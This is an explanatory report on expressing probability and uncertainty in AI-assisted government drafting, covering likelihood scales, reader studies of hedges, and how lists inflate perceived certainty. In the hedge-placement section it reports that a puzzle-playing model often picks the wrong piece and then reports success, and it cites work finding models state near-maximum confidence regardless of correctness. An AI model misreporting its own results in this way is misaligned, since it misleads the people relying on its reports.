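Intelligence agencies and the IPCC now use tables much like the one Kent couldn't get his colleagues to adopt. The US table is in ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards. The UK's, called the Probability Yardstick, is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts. The IPCC's scale comes from the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues.

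| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK Probability Yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
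| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. At 85%, the American would write "very likely" and the climate scientist only "likely". Their ranges for "very likely" overlap only between 90% and 95%.

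The scales also space their bands differently. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 37% has to choose the band above or below.

A ministry's paper on gas might draw on an American intelligence report, a British risk assessment and an IPCC chapter. If the assistant copies "unlikely" from all three into one paragraph, the word will have three meanings. The assistant should find out which scale each source used and include the probability range that scale assigns to the word.

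### Numbers beside the words

A table of definitions at the front of a report doesn't help much. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people gave valid estimates of the probability intended in each of eight sentences from IPCC reports. Budescu later summarised the work in a paper for the IPCC, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016).

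One group read the sentences as the IPCC prints them and had its table of definitions. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most put "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The other group saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their readings matched the IPCC's meaning more often, varied less, and differed less between languages. For the most extreme terms, the share of correct readings was twice that of the first group.

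Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked whether probability words add anything when numbers are given. Their 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States first saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. They then read a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

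| Wording of the forecast | Best estimates inside NATO's range |
|---|---|
| "Likely" or "unlikely" alone | 40% |
| The word with its range | 69% |
| The range alone | 69% |

When participants saw only the words, their median estimate for "likely" was almost the same as for "unlikely", and both were near 50%. More than a third of this group answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word with its numerical range. Mandel and Irwin think some of the people who answered near 50% meant "don't know". Looking at the scale again just before answering helped a little, but participants who did so still did much worse than those who had the numbers in the sentence.

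These participants came from an online panel, and an official who reads intelligence reports every week would probably understand "likely" better. The experiments also measured whether people understood the forecast, not whether it improved their decisions. Three in ten missed the range even when it was shown to them. Still, the results all point the same way, and adding the range takes only a few characters.

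PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so "55%" would look too precise. That objection is fair for "55%" but much weaker for "55–75%", which is how PHIA itself defines "likely". Budescu recommends printing the range with the word every time and narrowing it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". This is a good default for a drafting model, and the range stays with the sentence when officials copy it into another paper.

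### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose that the ministry hears from one official abroad, by telephone, that a neighbouring country would probably stop exporting electricity during a gas crisis. The official is well placed but has a reason to exaggerate, and nobody has confirmed the story. If the ministry thinks an export stop is more likely than not, it can write:

> If gas imports stop, the neighbouring country is likely (55–80%) to stop exporting electricity. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one unconfirmed call with an official who may want us to buy more from his country now.

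The 55–80% is the *likelihood*, or how probable the writer judges the event to be. The second sentence gives the *analytic confidence*, or how good the basis for that judgement is. A cabinet that knew only the likelihood might spend a lot of money on generators, but if it also knew the confidence, it might first send somebody to check.

Two estimates can both start out as "likely" but differ in how far new evidence would move them. If something happened in 7 of 10 past cases, its frequency is 70%, and three further cases in which it didn't happen lower that to 7/13, or 54%. If it happened in 700 of 1,000 cases, three such cases lower it to 700/1,003, which still rounds to 70%, so a minister can rely only on the second estimate.

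PHIA's analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader will take a sentence like "We have low confidence that exports will probably stop" to mean that exports probably won't stop.

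Likelihood and confidence are still connected. In an example from the National Intelligence University, an analyst can sensibly write that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will "probably" invade another, Freedonia, and have moderate confidence in that judgement. But "almost certainly" with low confidence makes no sense, since a weak basis can't justify an estimate so close to 100%. A drafting model can check its own text for this mismatch. If it has written "almost certain" based on one phone call, the stated likelihood is wrong.

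In practice, the labels have worked poorly. According to the same study, completed in 2019, more than a decade of revised guidance left American analysts and their readers confused, and most reports apparently defaulted to "moderate". The IPCC has had similar trouble. Its authors give a likelihood only when their confidence is high, so "likely" implies high confidence in an IPCC report but not in an intelligence report. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors had applied the system inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

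The most useful part of a confidence statement is the reason for it. The cabinet can't act on "moderate confidence" alone, but it knows what to check if the model adds that the claim rests on one unconfirmed call. If there is only room for the label or the reason, the model should keep the reason.

### How language models read these words

A drafting model has to understand probability words as well as write them, because its sources are full of them. In 2024, models were unreliable at this. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 123 people interpreted 17 expressions. GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from people's on 11 of them, and GPT-4's on 12. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 points away from the human one. For "we doubt", its median moved by 40 points when the researchers switched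 from English to Chinese.

Newer models do better. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, to give a probability for each of 11 expressions. They asked each model ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

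But on the words in between, models gave higher probabilities than people did. The widest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%, though some people take the word to mean almost zero and others about 50%. Most models also read "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do. If a model uses "unlikely" for a risk it puts at 30%, its readers may take it to mean 20%. In a ministry paper about dangers, understating a risk is worse than overstating it.

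Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was self-consistent by giving it a probability, having it choose a word for it, then asking separately what number the word stood for. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Four models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have got by answering 50 every time. An office that drafts with a large model and summarises with a small one may therefore change its probabilities without anybody noticing.

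In a real document, probability words are attached to claims, and a model's views about a claim can affect how it reads the word. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Belem and colleagues, in which models assigned a higher number to the same expression when they believed the statement it was attached to. People do this too, but the effect in models was much larger. Suppose a source calls a pipeline closure "unlikely", but the model's training has inclined it to expect closures. It may then read the word as 40% where the source's author meant 25%, and present its own opinion as the author's. When a source gives only a word, the safest course is to quote the word and name the source, and to add a number only if the source's scale supplies one.

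### Where a model's probability can come from

A probability range such as "(55–80%)" is only worth printing after a claim if it has a basis. A model will produce a range whenever someone asks for one, but that doesn't make the range reliable. Petridis and colleagues cite work in which models nearly always stated close to maximum confidence, whether or not their answers were right. A draft needs a better source for its probabilities, and there are a few candidates.

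The most useful is a *base rate*, meaning how often similar events have happened before. If demand was far above average in 4 of the last 40 Januaries, 10% is a sensible first estimate for next January. A record with no such events is informative too. If the chance of an interruption is p each winter and the winters are independent, the chance of seeing none in 40 winters is

(1 − p)⁴⁰

which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 7%. A ministry that has had 40 winters without an interruption can therefore say that the yearly risk is probably below 7%, supposing that the coming winter resembles the old ones. After a war or a change of government in the exporting country, it may not.

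A base rate also needs a period. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British departments estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of malicious acts over two. A risk of 10% a year comes to

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

over five years. On the British scale, the same danger is "highly unlikely" this winter and a "realistic possibility" over five winters. If the draft leaves the period out, the reader can't tell which is meant.

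Officials can also ask the model the same question many times and check how much the answers agree. If its estimates range from 20% to 70%, the draft shouldn't contain any one of them. But agreement is only weak evidence that an estimate is right. A model that has misread the storage statistics will probably misread them the same way twenty times. In the experiment by Petridis and colleagues, asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent, but their numbers stayed too high. The share of runs that reach a conclusion also isn't the probability that the conclusion is true. If 16 of 20 runs conclude that industry would face cuts first, that doesn't make it 80% likely.

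The remaining candidate is a forecasting record. If events that a model rated 80% likely have happened 65% of the time, a ministry can write 65% instead. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects such records by asking models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Lower scores are better. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures shouldn't be used to judge current ones.

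Even an excellent score shows only how one model, used in one way, did on one mix of questions, which may have had little to do with gas. The ministry can build a relevant record with little effort by having its assistant forecast the next week's gas demand and storage levels every Friday, then scoring the forecasts.

### When there is no probability to give

For some claims, none of these sources will exist. No record covers whether fertiliser plants reopen after a two-week gas crisis, and a model that has never forecast anything like it has no track record to borrow. The draft should then admit this and give the reason:

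> Some fertiliser plants may never reopen. This paper gives no probability, because neither document covers what happened to such plants after the last interruption. The plants' owners could say how long they can afford to keep them shut.

"May" is acceptable here because the next sentence explains why there is nothing better. Kent reserved "possible" for a similar use.

When an assistant doesn't know enough to estimate a probability, writing "50%" or "about as likely as not" would be a mistake. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because it is an estimate that the probability is between 33% and 66%. Models make this mistake as people do. When Petridis and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, what probability "impossible" stands for and why, it sometimes answered 50% on the grounds that it had no further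 context.

Admitting "we don't know" can also become an excuse. Kent thought that estimates were rarely impossible, and that analysts mostly avoided ones that were merely difficult. Under the IPCC guidance, authors who can't give a probability may be able to give a range, and failing that an order of magnitude or the direction of a change. The ministry can't say how likely permanent closures are, but it could say that they would reduce the country's fertiliser output, and perhaps by how much if one plant closed. A model should try each of these options before it writes that the likelihood is unknown.

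Officials may not like being told that something can't be estimated. In Kent's day, convention barred analysts from writing that an estimate was impossible, and readers who were refused one threatened to ask someone less qualified. Sometimes the analysts gave in and produced figures labelled as planning assumptions. In one case, they printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated the tables from the text.

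### From "may" to a number

Suppose that the ministry's assistant has written this sentence:

> Gas stocks may run out during the interruption.

A cabinet member can't use this claim. To improve it, the model first has to say exactly what would happen and under what conditions. Here, stocks would reach zero before imports resume if imports stopped for the first two weeks of January and electricity imports continued.

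The next step is to estimate the likelihood. Suppose the ministry expects to have 17.5 days' worth of gas left on January 1, as in the earlier cold-January example. That lasts two weeks unless demand is more than 25% above average. The official adds the ministry's weather and demand records, which show that early January was cold enough to push demand that high in 6 of the last 40 years, or 15%. Forty years is a short record, so a standard 95% interval for the underlying frequency is wide, from about 7% to 29%. It covers parts of both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" on the American scale, so the number is clearer than either term.

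The confidence depends mostly on the 17.5 days. If the ministry uses more gas than planned before Christmas and has only 14 days' worth left, any colder-than-average fortnight would exhaust it, and the chance rises to roughly 50%. An error of three and a half days in one assumption more than triples the risk. The weather record has its own weakness, since winters have been getting milder and the older years may exaggerate the danger. The model can now write:

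> If imports stop for the first two weeks of January, there is about a 15% chance (range 7–29%) that gas stocks run out before they resume. In 6 of the last 40 years, early January was cold enough to cause this. We have low confidence in the estimate because it assumes 17.5 days' worth of gas is left on January 1. With 14 days' worth, the chance would be about even. The storage figures for mid-December will show which is closer.

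The new version is about ten times as long as the old one. The extra length is justified here because the cabinet can still act on the claim by buying gas in December, but few claims in a cabinet paper need that much room.

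## What do readers do with hedges?

The energy ministry's sentence about a 15% chance of running out of gas is useful only if cabinet members respond to it differently than they would to a flat "stocks will last". Researchers have tested how people respond to hedged and confident wording, but mostly with online volunteers reading chatbot answers. In two sets of experiments, members of the public read official figures. None of the studies tested officials reading a paper from their own institution, so the ministry has to rely on results from other kinds of readers.

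### Right and wrong answers look alike

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its users. In the study, 301 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities.

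They compared the two with a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but their wording conveyed very little of it.

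In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Participants were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for official papers, where a paragraph of background could make a speculation more convincing.

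When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the model's answers more accurately, but their own answers did not improve. Most didn't know the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A minister can use a good hedge to identify which claim to doubt, but someone still has to find the correct answer.

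Confident wording may also discourage people from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture. The explanation often contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust varied little with the wording. These rates appear to pool flawed and flawless explanations, so some of the difference may come from false alarms.

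Whether participants reported an error depended more on the kind of error than on the tone. They reported one in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. The ministry's first draft had the second kind of error, because it left out the condition that enough gas remain in January.

### A hedge makes a true claim less persuasive

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to rate 24 claims from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. Half the claims were factual and half were opinions. The tone of the responses was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

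| Tone of the response | Average move towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points |
| Plain | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points |

Plain wording was the most persuasive, and most official drafts are written that way, so a guess in a draft can convince readers without a word like "undoubtedly". Responses with more facts, sources and statistics also persuaded people more.

The AI was always right on the factual claims, so participants who discounted its hedged answers learned less. Across both kinds of claim, beliefs moved away from the AI's position in 23% of trials with a hedged response, compared with about 18% of trials with the other tones. If the ministry hedges a figure that comes straight from its storage statistics, some readers may doubt it needlessly.

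### Where the hedge goes

The most direct test of hedge placement used a puzzle. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person who can't see the board describes which pieces to place, and an AI model (GPT-4.1) picks them out and places them. The model often picks the wrong piece, then reports success in words as vague as the instruction.

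The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom. For each move, participants said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were correct. Five groups judged the same moves with different information:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
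| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. The description helped a lot without a hedge, because people could compare the piece with the instruction. The nearest equivalent in a ministry paper is to give the source of a claim or the reason for it.

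For the third group, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on 36 wrong moves and no correct ones. Participants accepted 34% of those moves, compared with 59% in the group that saw only descriptions. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 74%, a drop small enough to be chance. These participants did about as well as the people who could see the board.

Real assistants have no answer key, so the fourth group saw hedges wherever the model's stated uncertainty was high. Hedges appeared on 42 moves, 29 of them wrong and 13 correct. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the correct moves fell from 87% to 49%, though the researchers report no significance test for this drop. Participants also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

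The third and fourth groups saw a similar number of hedges with the same wording, so the difference came from where the hedges were. But the model placed its hedges unusually poorly. Random placement would have put about 64% of them on wrong moves, since 64% of the moves were wrong, and the model put 69% there. The experiment therefore compares perfect placement with nearly random placement, and a good drafting model should fall between the two.

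Models don't place hedges much better when they write freely. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones without being asked to. At these rates, a model that wrote 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, would hedge about 25 of the wrong claims and 100 of the right ones. About four in five hedges would be on right claims, and about 75 wrong claims would have no hedge.

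A hedge on a claim that turns out to be true can still be right, however, because most of a well-calibrated writer's "likely" claims should come true. Every move in the puzzle had a right answer, but someone drafting a cabinet paper usually can't know which claims will prove wrong. They can know which claims have a source or a stated reason. Hedging the claims that have neither, such as the one about permanent closures of fertiliser plants, is the best available substitute for knowing which are wrong. None of these experiments tested hedges placed this way.

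Marking smaller units of text doesn't automatically help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

Participants who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% against 67%). Those who saw scores for each step searched the web less often (on 25% of questions against 34%). No format made people more accurate. The shading showed how predictable each word was to the model, not how well supported a claim was, so the study did not test hedged sentences. But the drop in searches suggests that an official might treat the markings as a substitute for checking.

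### Does admitting uncertainty cost an institution trust?

Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will make a ministry look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read only an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

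The table gives each combined effect as the difference in average trust divided by the spread (standard deviation) of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What readers saw beside the number | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

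The range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely reduced their trust in the people behind it. The vague sentence reduced both more. One of the experiments used immigration figures, and people's views on immigration did not change how they responded to the uncertainty. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice it as a hedge. They thought "an estimated 116,000" was as certain as "116,000".

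The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the figure of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably lower trust in it or in the statisticians.

A later replication, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), reached similar results. It surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding the range (10% to 34%) lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly lowered trust in the people who produced the number, and only by 0.12.

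A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, included projected deaths for the coming week, which is closer to what the ministry writes about. Giving that projection as a range had no measurable effect on trust, even though the range was wide, from 371 to 1,081 deaths.

So the objection is partly right, since uncertainty can lower trust in a number. But some of that loss is appropriate, because a reader who learns that 17% could be 34% should rely on the figure less. Kerr and colleagues never found that disclosing uncertainty raised trust, so no one should promise that it will. Both teams measured trust immediately after people read the text. They did not measure it after a confident figure turned out to be wrong, which is when an institution that had hidden its doubts would probably lose the most trust.

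The results support printing a range when there is one. They are less useful for speculation, for which the ministry often has no numbers. The sentence "Neither document covers whether they would restart" at least gives a reason for the doubt, unlike the vague sentence in the experiments, but no one has tested whether readers would trust it more.

### Too many hedges

The opposite worry is that readers will ignore caveats if they see them everywhere. Chatbot makers, for example, warn users that the models can make mistakes, yet Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers without checking. Such a warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help readers choose which ones to check.

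The same thing happens inside a paper. Suppose four of a paper's 20 claims are speculations, and an official has time to check four claims. If only the speculations are hedged, the official can check all of them. If every claim is hedged, four checks chosen at random will find 0.8 speculations on average. A drafter who adds "may" to the other 16 claims makes the speculations harder to find and gives readers a reason to doubt sound claims.

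There is less evidence that people get used to hedges. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared languages with different hedging habits. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them the opening words of AI answers to hard trivia questions in that language and in English. Participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on confidently worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

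Hedges are common in Japanese, and GPT-4o used more of them in Japanese than in English. But participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, so the extra hedges gave them little protection. This fits the idea that people discount hedges they see all the time, but it doesn't establish it, because participants also relied more on confident answers in Japanese, and the researchers compared languages instead of varying the number of hedges within one. Ministries that translate their papers may find that a hedge that works in one language is too weak in another.

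The remedy for too many hedges is to remove them from well-supported claims. Cutting hedges evenly throughout a paper would leave some guesses in plain wording, the most persuasive tone in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

### From chatbot users to officials

Most of the evidence on acceptance and reliance comes from chatbot users who had little at stake and often knew little about the subject. An energy official might spot a wrong claim about gas storage that these participants would miss, and can ask a colleague. But the official has less reason to distrust a ministry paper, whereas some participants in the medical experiment said they checked answers because chatbots had misled them before.

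Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" did. Official papers are usually impersonal, so their hedges may have weaker effects than the ones in chatbot experiments.

For these reasons, the ministry shouldn't expect a well-placed hedge to cut belief in a wrong claim by 25 percentage points, as it did in the puzzle. The finding that placement matters is more likely to carry over, because hedges that are equally common on strong and weak claims can't help readers tell which are weak. The trust experiments used the right kind of text, but their readers were members of the public judging a single statistic, not ministers weighing twenty claims before a decision.

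A ministry could run an inexpensive test of how its own readers respond to hedges. It could give two groups of staff different versions of a past paper, one with hedges only on the unsupported claims and the other with hedges throughout, and record which claims each group asks about.

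## Why do lists sound more certain than they are, and what should replace them?

The official at the energy ministry asked for "the ten most likely consequences" of a two-week interruption of gas imports. An assistant that takes the request literally might return this:

> 1. Gas stocks will fall sharply.
> 2. Industry will face rationing.
> 3. Fertiliser plants will shut down.
> 4. Wholesale gas prices will spike.
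> 5. Electricity prices will rise.
> 6. Food prices will rise.
> 7. Some fertiliser plants will close permanently.
> 8. Small businesses will lay off staff.
> 9. Neighbouring countries will restrict electricity exports.
> 10. Public trust in the government will fall.

Every item is plausible, and a cabinet member can read the list in twenty seconds, but all ten items look equally well supported. The ministry has a record of industry losing gas in an earlier interruption and no evidence about public trust, yet each claim appears as a single line with the word "will".

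The list also drops the links between claims. The ministry expected food prices to rise only because some fertiliser plants might never reopen, but the list puts food prices before the closures. Item 9 contradicts the paper's assumption that the neighbours will keep exporting electricity. A drafter who had to put both in one paragraph would probably have noticed the contradiction.

Ten numbered items also look like the whole answer, but this list omits the danger the cabinet most needs to know about. The ministry's records give about a 15% chance that gas stocks run out before imports resume. The wording of the request excluded this risk because 15% isn't "most likely".

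Finally, the assistant had to reach ten. Suppose that the documents support three consequences, each with an 80% chance, and that the assistant adds seven guesses that each have a 30% chance. The expected number that come true is

3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.3 = 4.5

so the share of the list that comes true falls from 80% to 45%, and nothing on the page shows where the guesses begin.

### The arithmetic of ten likely things

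Even a list without guesses can mislead. Suppose that all ten consequences really are 80% likely. On average, two of them will fail to happen. If they are also independent, so that one happening doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. The chance that at least two fail is 62%. A cabinet that reads ten confident lines and plans for all of them is planning for a winter that has about a one-in-nine chance of happening.

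The consequences of a gas shortage are not independent, because a cold fortnight makes most of them worse. Suppose that there is a one-in-four chance of a hard January, in which each consequence has a 95% chance, and that each has a 75% chance otherwise. Each is still 80% likely overall, and two still fail on average. But the chance that all ten happen rises to

0.25 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.75 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

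If a draft lists ten consequences that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% if they are independent and 80% if they always happen together or not at all. Readers can't tell which figure is closer unless the draft explains how the consequences are connected.

Links also affect how likely a single item is. Suppose that the operator cuts gas to industry, fertiliser plants then stop, fertiliser runs short in spring, and food prices rise. If each step has an 80% chance once the one before it has happened, and can't happen otherwise, their overall chances are 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%. A drafter who thinks of each step as "likely" and gives each its own bullet has called the last one likely, though a 41% chance is "unlikely" on the scale that US intelligence analysts use.

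### Readers overlook what a list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts all the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (a 2012 chapter, first published as an article in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches.

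Students who saw the full tree put about 39 cases under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, and about 8 under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches. They should have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics did better but still made only about half the adjustment they should have.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Energy officials would presumably notice more gaps in a list about gas than other cabinet readers would, but still miss some.

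Participants gave too little weight to other causes even though the fault tree included a branch for "all other problems." The common remedy of adding a last bullet such as "other consequences are possible" will probably do little for the ministry's list, so the draft should name what it leaves out.

### Spelling out a possibility makes it seem likelier

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). On this account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s stands for how much support a description brings to mind, the judged probability of A rather than B is

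s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

and spelling out the cases that A covers usually increases s(A).

Suppose a minister weighs "stocks will last", with a support of 6, against "something will go wrong with stocks", with a support of 2. The minister judges the chance of trouble to be 2/8, or 25%. A drafter then replaces the second description with "a cold spell, a frozen valve, a leak or some other problem", which brings more to mind and has a support of 3. The minister now judges the chance to be 3/9, or 33%, although nothing about the stocks has changed.

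Doctors do this as well. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a longer list with three more diagnoses, which the short version covered under "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave that category 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

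In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The man could have only one of these outcomes, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When there were just two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students' estimates added up to 99%. So the doctors were neglecting alternatives that nobody had listed, not simply overrating whatever the researchers asked about.

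The length of a list can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, and added that many diagnoses were possible. When the only example was sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When the examples also included four more serious conditions, 32% did. A ministry that lists five ways an interruption could harm hospitals may get more money for hospitals than a ministry with the same evidence that writes "hospitals could be affected".

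The effect has exceptions. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found cases in which the estimates for two complementary possibilities added up to less than 100%, which support theory doesn't allow for. Listing can also correct a judgement. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors who have settled on one diagnosis to spell out the alternatives in equal detail. Similarly, if the minister is already sure that stocks will last, a list of ways they might run out is useful.

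### When experts imagine many futures

Scenario papers describe possibilities in detail, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political experts' forecasts for almost twenty years, tested how such detail affects the probabilities people assign. Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* describes an exercise in which experts judged whether Canada would break up. They first answered the simple question, and their probabilities added up to 100%. They then rated many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and their probabilities added up to 158% on average.

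Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". The foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the probabilities they gave in this exercise added up to 209%, because being open-minded made them take each vivid story seriously. Econlib (2006) reports that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, and that the exercise raised experts' probabilities for events that never happened.

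Collins notes that after the numbers were scaled back to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were still less accurate, and no better than the hedgehogs'. To see why, suppose an expert gives a break-up a 20% chance and unity 80%, then splits only the break-up into six stories whose probabilities add up to 78%. The total is now 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 leaves the break-up at 49%, more than twice the original estimate, because only the break-up's probability was inflated.

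Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training. One kind, about 45 minutes of scenario training, taught people to imagine more futures but also warned them not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Those forecasters were more accurate than people with no training, though less accurate than people who had learned to use base rates and average several estimates. The scenario training also covered other things, such as decision trees, so the warning may not explain their greater accuracy.

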